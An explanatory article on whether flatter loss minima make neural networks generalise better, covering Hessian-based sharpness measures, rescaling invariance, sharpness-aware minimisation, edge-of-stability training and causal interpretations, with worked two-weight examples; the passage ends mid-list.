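# Does a flatter loss minimum make a neural network generalise better?

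## What is the sharpness of a minimum, and why might it affect generalisation?

The sharpness of a trained neural network is how much its training loss rises when its weights change slightly. A network is flat if its loss barely rises. Since the 1990s, many researchers have expected flat networks to do better on new data, and this has influenced both deep learning theory and the way people train networks.

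A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train an image classifier, for example, a computer runs it on labelled pictures and computes the training loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels a low probability and close to zero when it gives them a probability near one. At each step, the usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), picks a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. The weights are at a minimum when no small change to them lowers the training loss.

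Users care about the test error, the error rate on data that played no part in training. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network can have a small gap and still be a poor classifier, for example with 20% training error and 21% test error. If a network makes no mistakes on its training data, the gap equals the test error. Some researchers compute the gap from losses instead of error rates, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*.

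Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, because they have more weights than training examples and many different minima achieve this fit. SGD can drive training error to about zero even when the labels are random, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, but a network trained on random labels learns nothing useful about new images. Training loss alone therefore cannot distinguish minima that generalise from those that don't, but sharpness might.

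### Curvature, λmax and the trace

If a network has a single weight w and the loss ½λw², the minimum is at w = 0. The slope at any point is λw, and the second derivative, which measures curvature, is λ everywhere. A larger λ makes the valley around the minimum narrower.

With many weights, the second derivatives of the loss form a square table called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j describes how the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions whose curvatures are called its eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the table's diagonal entries. For two weights a and b with loss ½(100a² + b²), λmax is 100 and the trace is 101.

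Researchers usually define sharpness in terms of the loss. Here, L(w) is the training loss at weights w, and δ is a change to the weights.

- Worst-case sharpness of radius ρ is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all disturbances of length at most ρ.
- Average-case sharpness is the average value of L(w + δ) − L(w) when every weight receives an independent random nudge with mean zero and standard deviation ρ.

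For small disturbances the two definitions lead back to the Hessian. The loss near w is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. At a minimum g is zero and only the last term remains. Measured along the Hessian's special directions, that term is half the sum of each eigenvalue times the square of the disturbance in its direction. The most harmful disturbance spends its whole length ρ on the steepest direction, which makes worst-case sharpness about ½ρ²λmax. A random disturbance has an average square of ρ² in every direction, so average-case sharpness is about ½ρ² times the trace. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, prove more general versions of both formulas.

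The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (λmax) and its trace can rank the same networks in opposite orders, so calling one network "sharper" than another means little without naming the measure. Suppose network A has curvature 100 in one direction, network B has curvature 0.1 in 10,000 directions, and both are flat in all other directions. A has the larger λmax (100 against 0.1), but B has the larger trace (1,000 against 100).

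The formulas are also derived for a minimum, but training often stops before reaching one. Away from a minimum, the gradient term dominates the worst-case increase in loss, which becomes roughly ρ times the length of the gradient. The average-case formula still holds, because the gradient's effects cancel across random disturbances. For larger ρ the approximation fails, and researchers have to evaluate the loss at disturbed weights, either by searching for the worst disturbance or by sampling random ones.

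### Three arguments for flat minima

The most common argument is that a mismatch between the training and test losses matters more at a sharp minimum. The test loss, plotted against the weights, should look much like the training loss but slightly shifted, because a finite training set never matches the world exactly. Take ½λw² again, with λ = 1 for a flat minimum and λ = 100 for a sharp one, and suppose that the test curve is the training curve shifted sideways by 0.1. Training leaves the weight at 0, where the test loss is ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.005 for the flat minimum and ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 for the sharp one, a hundred times more.

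The conclusion from this picture depends on both curves shifting by the same distance. If the sharp curve shifted by only 0.01, its test loss would be ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005, the same as the flat curve's. The picture does not explain why the shifts should be equal, and rescaling the weights can change a minimum's sharpness and the size of the shift together without changing the network's outputs.

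An older argument comes from data compression. The minimum description length principle, which Hinton and van Camp applied to networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple* (1993), states that the best model of some data minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber connected this total to the shape of the loss in a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and developed the argument at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They fix a tolerable error and draw the largest box around the trained weights inside which the error stays tolerable. The wider the box along a weight, the fewer digits that weight needs. In the example, if the tolerable loss is 0.005, the flat minimum allows w to be off by 0.1 and the sharp one by only 0.01, so the sharp weight needs one more decimal digit, or about 3.3 more bits.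 Summed over all the weights, the saving gives a network at a flat minimum a shorter description, which the principle favours.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a training method on this idea that minimises the error and the number of bits together. They tested it on a small classification task with 200 noisy training points, where the lowest possible error was 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit across ten runs, while their method ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. Their method also switched off all but one hidden unit, so the experiment supports the benefit of simple networks at least as directly as the benefit of flat minima.

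PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") put the idea into a theorem. Before looking at the data, choose a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, for instance a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ for each weight. Then train the network, and blur the trained weights w with random noise of the same width σ. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m training examples, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, write the guarantee for the blurred network as

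average test loss ≤ training loss + average-case sharpness + 4√[(‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/p)) / m],

which holds with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training data. Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the last term is a charge for how far training has moved the weights from the prior, in units of σ. Doubling σ cuts ‖w‖²/(2σ²) to a quarter, but it roughly quadruples the sharpness term, which for small σ is ½σ² times the trace. At a flat minimum one can afford a large σ, and the total comes out lower.

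### Why a bound need not predict anything

The theorem is valid, but it gives only an upper bound on the test loss, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. Dziugaite and Roy searched numerically for the tightest such bounds for networks that sort handwritten digits into two classes. Their bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22%, whereas an estimate from held-out data gave about 3%. Because the bounds are so loose, a network with a bound of 16% could easily make more mistakes than one with a bound of 22%.

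A quantity's presence in a valid generalisation bound is weak evidence that it matters in practice, and Andriushchenko and colleagues use the VC dimension to make this point. The VC dimension is roughly the number of examples a family of networks can fit whatever their labels, and classical bounds get worse as it grows. But when Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, and wider networks had lower test error despite their higher VC dimension.

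Sharpness is also only one term in the bound. Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on random ones, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Among the smaller networks, those trained on random labels had *lower* worst-case sharpness, although they could not generalise at all. When the researchers plotted average-case sharpness against the bound's weight-norm term, the networks trained on true labels came out clearly better. They concluded that sharpness has to be considered together with a measure of the weights' size.

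### The large-batch experiments

Few people pursued the idea for many years, until a practical problem revived it. Large batches let engineers spread each training step over many processors, but networks trained that way tended to do worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. They ran each combination from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. Two networks were fully connected, one for MNIST and one for the speech data set TIMIT. The other four were convolutional image classifiers of two designs, for CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

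Their measure is a form of worst-case sharpness. Each weight w may move by at most 0.001 × (|w| + 1), and an optimiser searches for the highest loss within these limits. The score is the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
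| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch network was less accurate on test data and its minimum was sharper, by factors from about 9 to more than 200. But the increase in sharpness did not reliably predict the drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose more than 160-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on CIFAR-100, where sharpness rose least, accuracy fell by about 3 points. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss climbed quickly along only about 5% of directions.

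Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the gradient. A gradient from 256 examples is a rough estimate, and its errors can push the weights out of a narrow valley but not out of a wide one. With thousands of examples, the errors are too small to do this. To test the explanation, they trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), saved the weights after each epoch, and continued from every saved point with large batches. The runs that continued from the earliest points ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those that started after enough small-batch epochs ended in flatter minima with better accuracy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) lists two assumptions behind this kind of account: that flat minima generalise better, and that gradient descent tends to find them. The noise explanation concerns the second assumption.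 The large-batch results offer only correlational evidence on the first, because batch size changed both the sharpness and the test accuracy.

One of the paper's own experiments weakens the case that sharpness causes poor generalisation, because most of the accuracy gap disappeared while a large difference in sharpness remained. Keskar and colleagues repeated the image experiments with data augmentation, which randomly flips, rotates and shifts the training pictures. The large-batch networks then came within 1.6 points of the small-batch networks' accuracy on two tasks and exceeded it on the other two. Their sharpness scores fell by a factor of between about 1.6 and 3, but still ranged from 104 to 469. Each was more than three times the score of the matching small-batch network, which had trained without augmentation.

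Later work also traced part of the problem to the number of weight updates. An epoch of CIFAR-10 contains about 196 updates with batches of 256 but only ten with batches of 5,000. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) attributed the lost accuracy to this shortage and recovered it by adapting the number of updates. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), adjusting the learning rate (the size of each step) allowed batches of up to 8,192 images with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

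### Sharpness as a training target

If flat minima generalise better, one can try to find them during training. Foret and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known method for this, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Ordinary training minimises L(w), whereas SAM minimises the highest loss within distance ρ of w, which equals L(w) plus the worst-case sharpness. A PAC-Bayes argument also motivates this objective.

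Finding the exact worst point at every step would cost far too much, so SAM approximates it with two gradients:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w, and move a distance ρ straight uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at this worse point, go back to w, and take an ordinary descent step from there using the new gradient.

If SAM starts at w = 0.1 on each of the two example curves, with ρ = 0.05, the uphill step takes it to w = 0.15. The slope rises from 0.10 to 0.15 on the flat curve and from 10 to 15 on the sharp one. SAM uses the larger slope for its update, so the extra push, λρ, grows with the curvature λ. With many weights and a small ρ, the gradient after the uphill step is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖, so the Hessian H affects the update without being computed explicitly. Each step needs two gradient calculations, about twice the work of SGD.

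SAM does reach flatter minima. For one network, Foret and colleagues measured a λmax of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. SAM also improved test accuracy, though not necessarily by flattening the minimum. Cheng and colleagues warn that a quantity that is useful to penalise during training may not be a good predictor of generalisation. Their example is weight decay, which penalises large weights and often improves test performance. Yet the size of the weights doesn't reliably predict which of many trained networks will generalise, because one can multiply the weights of one layer and divide those of the next by the same factor without changing any output.

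## Can sharpness be measured when rescaling the weights changes it?

If a network's hidden units apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. This works because, for example, max(0, 10z) equals 10 · max(0, z). Such a change, called a reparametrisation, cannot affect test error, but it can change λmax, the trace and the worst-case sharpness by huge factors.

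### The rescaling argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against the claim that flat minima generalise better. A network with only two weights, f(x) = a·b·x, illustrates their argument. It has no ReLU, but multiplying a and dividing b by the same nonzero number still leaves the function unchanged. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits the example perfectly and computes f(x) = x.

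The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two places. At ab = 1 its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is zero. This eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the loss stays constant. The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so the other one is

λmax = a² + b².

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but λmax is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second. For disturbances of length 0.1, the worst-case sharpness is about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where such a disturbance can set b, and therefore the output, to zero.

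Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network, any minimum whose Hessian is not zero has an equivalent with arbitrarily large λmax. Multiplying the weights of layer A by α and dividing those of layer B by α leaves the network's function unchanged, but it divides the curvature within A by α² and multiplies the curvature within B by α². In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so a measure that tolerates a few sharp directions has the same problem.

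Measuring the volume of the flat region fails in a different way, because it makes every minimum infinitely flat. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with nearly constant error. In the example, the weights for which ab lies within 0.1 of 1 form a strip along the curve ab = 1. At each a, the strip has width 0.2/a in the b direction, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same happens in any ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless a layer's weights are all zero.

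In the example, rescaling can sharpen the minimum without limit but cannot push λmax below 2. Some common designs remove this lower limit. Weight normalisation, for instance, writes a weight vector as a length s times a direction v/‖v‖ and trains s and v separately. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100, so rescaling v can make the minimum arbitrarily flat or sharp in v.

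The argument proves that λmax alone cannot determine generalisation, since (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same test error on any data. The same holds for the trace and for worst-case sharpness at a fixed radius. The argument does not establish how often training produces points like (10, 0.1), and if such points are rare, sharpness could still predict test error among trained networks. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima which generalise well in practice tend to be flatter.

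In the two-weight example, the minimum that training reaches depends on the starting point and the learning rate. The gradient is b(ab − 1) for a and a(ab − 1) for b, so a² − b² stays constant when the steps are very small. Small positive starting weights then lead to a point near (1, 1), while a start at (10, 0) leads almost exactly to (10, 0.1). Larger steps rule out the sharp point because, near a minimum, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, use this to show that gradient descent can settle only where the largest curvature, λmax, is at most 2/η. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20. At (10, 0.1) the largest curvature is about 100, so the factor is about −9 and a small error would grow ninefold at every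 step.

### Scaling the disturbance by the weight

In the example, rescaling raises a² and lowers the curvature along a, which is b², by the same factor. Their product stays at 1, which suggests multiplying curvature by the size of the weights. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, derive such a product from a PAC-Bayes bound. In such a bound, the noise width σ trades sharpness against the size of the weights. If each layer may have its own σ, a layer with weights W contributes about

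Hσ² + ‖W‖²/(Cσ²),

where H is the sum of the layer's diagonal Hessian entries and C is the same constant for all layers. The best choice of σ brings this down to 2‖W‖√(H/C), the size of the weights times the square root of the curvature, up to a constant. For the layers a and b of the example, ‖W‖√H is 1 at every point with ab = 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues then refine the measure to give every row and column of a weight matrix its own width, because one can also rescale a single hidden unit.

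Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, built the same idea into worst-case sharpness. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all disturbances δ with

‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division runs weight by weight. If ‖·‖ is the largest entry, each weight may move by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. If it is the ordinary length, the squares of the relative changes may add up to at most ρ².

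To see why rescaling has no effect, let c be a list of positive factors, one per weight, such that multiplying each weight by its factor never changes the network's outputs.

1. At the rescaled weights cw, adaptive sharpness is the largest value of L(cw + δ) − L(cw) over all δ with ‖δ/(c|w|)‖ ≤ ρ.
2. Write δ as cδ′. The factors cancel in the condition, which becomes ‖δ′/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, the same as at the original weights.
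3. The disturbed weights are cw + cδ′ = c(w + δ′).
4. Multiplying by c changes no output, so L(c(w + δ′)) = L(w + δ′) and L(cw) = L(w). Both maxima therefore cover the same disturbances and the same losses.

Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, at a minimum and for small ρ, adaptive sharpness with the ordinary length is ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of an adjusted Hessian, where the entry in row i and column j is multiplied by |wᵢ||wⱼ|. In the example, the diagonal entries become b²·a² = 1 and a²·b² = 1, and the mixed entries become 1·|ab| = 1. The largest eigenvalue of this two-by-two matrix of ones is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

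Andriushchenko and colleagues also check which rescalings this covers in two current designs. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections and batch normalisation layers, which standardise the values passing through them and multiply the result by a trained scale. One can multiply that scale by α and divide the next convolution's weights by α, or multiply a convolution's weights by any α if batch normalisation follows it. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and combine information from different patches in attention layers. In these networks, one can move a factor between a normalisation layer and the linear layer after it, between the query and key weight matrices, whose product sets the attention, or between two successive linear layers. One can also rescale the first linear layer on its own, because normalisation follows it.

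None of these changes affects adaptive sharpness, although the exchange of scale between two successive linear layers preserves the outputs only approximately. Transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, between those layers, and its output does not grow in exact proportion to its input. GELU(1) is 0.84, whereas GELU(10)/10 is 1.00. Attention layers also have symmetries that mix weights with one another. Scaling each weight separately does not account for these symmetries, but a newer measure, geodesic sharpness, is designed to. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) proposes treating all equivalent versions of a shallow network as a single point and measuring curvature there.

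Adaptive sharpness does not let weights that equal zero move, so it ignores them however strongly the loss would react. For stability, Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each |w|, which lets zero weights move but makes the invariance to rescaling approximate. Keskar and colleagues used a limit of the same form, 0.001 × (|w| + 1), but its constant is much larger, so the limit is nearly the same for all weights far below 1 in size.

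Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the correction matters for networks trained in the ordinary way. They varied the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training), then compared sharpness with the generalisation gap using Kendall's τ. This rank correlation is the share of model pairs that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With the ordinary length, τ was 0.17 for unadjusted worst-case sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. With the largest-entry norm, the values were 0.26 and 0.62.

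The biggest change was among networks that differed only in weight decay, where τ rose from −0.30 to 0.53 with the ordinary length. This makes sense because weight decay shrinks the weights. Among networks that differed only in dropout, τ fell from 0.10 to −0.09. Ordinary training therefore produces differences in scale large enough to distort unadjusted sharpness, at least on small image data sets like those used here.

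### Relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from a single layer of the network. Let φ be the list of values, or features, that the layer receives for some input, and w the layer's weight matrix. For any matrix A,

w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ,

so changing the features has the same effect as changing the weights in proportion to themselves. If the loss barely reacts to such weight changes, it barely reacts to small changes in the features either, and one can think of a new example as a training example with slightly different features. Their measure of relative flatness is

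κ = Σ (w_s · w_s′) × trace(H_s,s′), summed over all pairs of rows s and s′.

Here w_s is the row of weights leading into unit s, and H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to one weight from row s and one from row s′. A low κ means a flat minimum. In the two-weight example, with b as the chosen layer, κ = b² × a² = 1 at every point with ab = 1.

Rescaling whole layers leaves relative flatness unchanged, but rescaling a single feature that enters the chosen layer can change it. Suppose a layer has one unit, two weights of 1 and two features of 1, and the loss has curvature 1 with respect to the unit's output. Then κ = (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4. If one feature is multiplied by 10 and its weight is divided by 10, κ becomes (0.01 + 1) × (100 + 1) ≈ 102, although the output has not changed. Petzka and colleagues remove this problem by dividing each feature by its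 spread over the training data before computing κ.

Their theory links κ to the generalisation gap under two conditions. The training examples must be representative of the data in feature space, and the labels must be locally constant, meaning that small changes in the features do not change the correct answer. The researchers tested the second condition on artificial data, drawing two clusters of points for each of two classes and varying the distance between the clusters. For each distance they drew 100 data sets of 500 points. κ correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap when the classes were further apart, and the correlation disappeared when the labels were not locally constant.

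They also trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, to 110 minima on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated with the generalisation gap more strongly than the trace of the Hessian, the length of the weight vector, a PAC-Bayes measure or the Fisher–Rao norm.

κ covers only one layer, so its link to generalisation depends on the other layers having produced good features. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025), which measures κ at the last hidden layer, describes how this can fail. A network might gather the training examples of each class into a tight cluster but send test examples to the wrong clusters. The last layer would then be flat even though the network misclassified the test examples.

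The Fisher–Rao norm covers the whole network. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, define it as

‖w‖_FR = √E[(w · ∇ℓ)²],

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example and E is the average over examples. The product w · ∇ℓ is the rate at which that loss changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage. For ReLU networks without biases (constants added to a unit's input), they prove that it equals D · f(x) · ∂ℓ/∂f, where D is the number of weight layers. The weights enter this formula only through the output f(x), so reparametrisation cannot change the norm. In the example with ab = 0.9, the product is 2 × 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.18, and the norm is 0.18 at both (0.9, 1) and (9, 0.1).

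The norm measures curvature only in the direction in which all weights grow together. Its square equals the average curvature in that direction if one draws the labels from the network's own predicted probabilities, but the actual training labels can give a very different value. For example, at ab = 1 the gradient on the training example is zero, so the norm computed with its actual label is also zero, while the curvature along the weight vector is 4.

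Researchers also apply the formula to networks the theorem doesn't cover. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) sets D by counting layers with weights, which gives 21 for a ResNet, 18 for VGG19 (a plain convolutional network) and 26 for a vision transformer. The transformer's GELU units do not meet the theorem's assumptions, so its score is only a rough guide.

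### Confident classifiers look flat

Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. A classifier computes one raw output, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the largest. The cross-entropy loss converts the logits into probabilities and takes −ln of the correct class's probability. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying the weights of its last layer by 10 pushes the probabilities of the correct classes towards 1 and the loss towards 0. No prediction changes, so training and test error stay the same. The invariance proof does not apply because the logits change.

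With one weight w, two classes and a single example x = 1, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)). The table gives this loss and its second derivative times w². For small ρ, that product is the average-case adaptive sharpness divided by ½ρ².

| Weight w | Training loss | Second derivative × w² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000008 |

The decisions are the same in all three rows, yet adaptive sharpness falls by a factor of about 200,000.

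Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed logit normalisation to remove this effect. Before computing the loss, one divides the logits f₁, …, f_K of each example by their standard deviation:

f̃ᵢ = fᵢ / √[(1/K) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²],

where f̄ is their mean. The logits (4, 1, 1) and (40, 10, 10) both become about (2.83, 0.71, 0.71). The researchers describe this choice of loss as a heuristic, and it removes too much when there are only two classes. The normalised logits then always differ by exactly 2, so the loss depends only on whether the prediction is right and has no curvature at all.

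They trained 100 networks for each combination of design and data set, using data with between 0% and 100% random labels. For a ResNet variant on CIFAR-10, the correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.71 for the trace of the Hessian and 0.91 for their normalised measure. But they computed the trace with ordinary cross-entropy and their own measure with normalised logits, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement in correlation came from correcting for weight scale and how much from correcting for confidence.

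### Flat solutions that overfit

Confident predictions also allow a flat network to overfit. Rescaling arguments like that of Dinh and colleagues could not easily show this, because rescaling leaves the function unchanged, and a fixed function can have a lowest possible sharpness, like the 2 in the two-weight example. Qiao and Wang prove that such overfitting is possible for networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units. They use the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), the two-class form of cross-entropy with labels y = ±1.

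They take n equally spaced training points and any labels at all, including random ones. For every level of confidence γ, there are weights that give an output of γ on the correct side at every training point, with

λmax ≤ constant × (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For n = 10, the expression after the constant is 3.4 at γ = 5, 0.045 at γ = 10 and 0.000004 at γ = 20. A network can therefore fit noisy labels perfectly at an arbitrarily flat minimum. Under squared loss, however, earlier work proved that flat solutions of such networks cannot overfit.

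Training can reach such solutions, at least on tiny data sets. Qiao and Wang trained a network with 20 hidden units on ten points with coin-flip labels, using a learning rate of 1 for 100,000 steps. The network fitted the labels, and λmax fell towards zero, far below the stability limit of 2. With 80 to 400 points and random starting weights, their networks did not drift towards infinite confidence.

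Flatness still gives a guarantee when the network has low confidence at some training points. A training point is uncertain if the network's output there lies between −γ and γ. Qiao and Wang prove that flatness limits how much the learned function can bend between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, and a function that bends little cannot follow noisy labels up and down. The limit is tightest in the middle of this range. It loosens in proportion to n/n_γ, where n is the number of training points and n_γ is the number of uncertain ones, and to (1 + e^(−γ))²/e^(−γ), which is about 5 for γ = 1, 150 for γ = 5 and 22,000 for γ = 10. Flatness therefore puts very little constraint on a network that is confident almost everywhere.

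This result alone does not rule out the overfitting solutions, because a network may have no uncertain points. Qiao and Wang therefore also assume that the network's test loss approaches the best possible value as the data grow, however slowly. If the network's outputs also stay bounded and it fits the training data in the uncertain range at least as well as the true function does, flatness speeds up this convergence in that range to a nearly optimal rate, with the excess test loss shrinking roughly as n^(−2/5). They can replace the assumption about test loss with a limit on how fast the weights grow with n, but that limit already guarantees a shrinking generalisation gap without flatness.

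## What would show that sharpness causes good generalisation?

Debates about flat minima often mix up four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Flatness predicts good generalisation: among networks trained in different ways, the flatter ones tend to have lower test error. A rank correlation near zero counts against this claim.
- Flatness is sufficient: every very flat network generalises well. One very flat network with a high test error refutes it.
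- Flatness is necessary: every network that generalises well is flat. One sharp network with a low test error refutes it.
- Flatness causes good generalisation: if someone changes the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches, test error changes as a result. Testing this takes an experiment.

Andriushchenko and colleagues call the prediction claim the strong hypothesis, because a high correlation between sharpness and generalisation would suggest a possible causal link. They call the sufficiency claim the weak hypothesis. If sharpness means λmax, the rescaled weights of Dinh and colleagues show that flatness is not necessary for good generalisation. Qiao and Wang's networks fit random labels at arbitrarily flat minima, so flatness is not sufficient either. Han and colleagues argue that flatness is potentially necessary, but they use relative flatness and assume that the training examples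 represent the data well.

The causal claim can survive both refutations. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it and some people who never smoked do.

### Two causal pictures

In the large-batch experiments of Keskar and colleagues, networks trained with small batches were flatter and more accurate on test data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, distinguish two explanations for correlations of this kind. Applied to batch size, they are:

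- Batch size → sharpness → generalisation. Small batches lead to flat minima, and the flatness lowers test error.
- Batch size → sharpness and, separately, batch size → generalisation. Small batches have both effects, and flatness does nothing by itself.

If batch size affects sharpness and test error separately, it is a confounder, a third factor that makes the two correlate. An experiment that varies batch size and measures both would give the same data whether or not sharpness affects test error. If flatness does lower test error, other methods of flattening the minimum should help too, but otherwise there would be no reason to expect this. Batch size could also affect test error partly through sharpness and partly by another route.

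### How the learning rate limits λmax

The learning rate is a natural confounder because it affects λmax directly. As the two-weight example showed, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from a minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so training is stable only if λmax is below 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both distances shrink towards zero. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the weights swing back and forth along the steep direction, each swing 20% wider than the last.

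This explains why λmax can't stay far above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training, where each step uses all the training examples, λmax doesn't usually stay far below 2/η either. Gradient descent tends to move into sharper regions until λmax reaches 2/η. The weights then oscillate and the loss spikes, but training recovers, and λmax hovers at or just above 2/η while the loss keeps falling over the long run. The researchers call this regime the edge of stability. A learning rate of 0.05 therefore gives a λmax near 40, and 0.005 gives one near 400, if λmax would otherwise rise past those values.

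The learning rate η holds λmax down to a limit of about 2/η. In one experiment, a small network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 2/200, which was cut to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. λmax began to rise immediately and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300. The learning rate can make a very large difference to λmax. For a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 data, λmax climbed from about 6 to about 2,228 when training imitated infinitely small steps, but at η = 0.16, a practical setting, the limit is 12.5. Training at that rate took 329 steps, whereas using a rate small enough to keep λmax below the limit throughout would have taken more than 16,000.

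Other settings also affect λmax. With Polyak momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, or 76 instead of 40 for η = 0.05 and β = 0.9. Under cross-entropy loss, λmax usually drops at the end of training because the network's growing confidence flattens the loss.

With mini-batches, λmax does not settle at a predictable value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower it. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that the curvature of each mini-batch's own loss along that mini-batch's gradient, averaged over mini-batches, settles at 2/η. λmax is generally smaller. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a formula in which the gap between λmax and 2/η is proportional to the learning rate and to the variance of the gradient noise, which falls as 1/b for batch size b. If the other terms in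 the formula stay the same, halving the batch size doubles the gap.

None of this is evidence about test error, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that λmax is connected to generalisation. For the learning rate to be a confounder, it must also affect generalisation by a route other than sharpness. One candidate is that SGD's finite steps are known to act roughly like a penalty on the size of the mini-batch gradients, with a strength proportional to η/b. This penalty could change which function the network learns, whatever happens to λmax.

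### Why nobody can change sharpness alone

Test error depends only on the function a network computes, so the ideal experiment, which would change sharpness and hold everything else fixed, could not change test error. Any intervention on sharpness that does change test error must also change that function.

The available interventions all run into this problem:

- Rescaling the trained weights changes λmax without changing the function, so the test error cannot respond.
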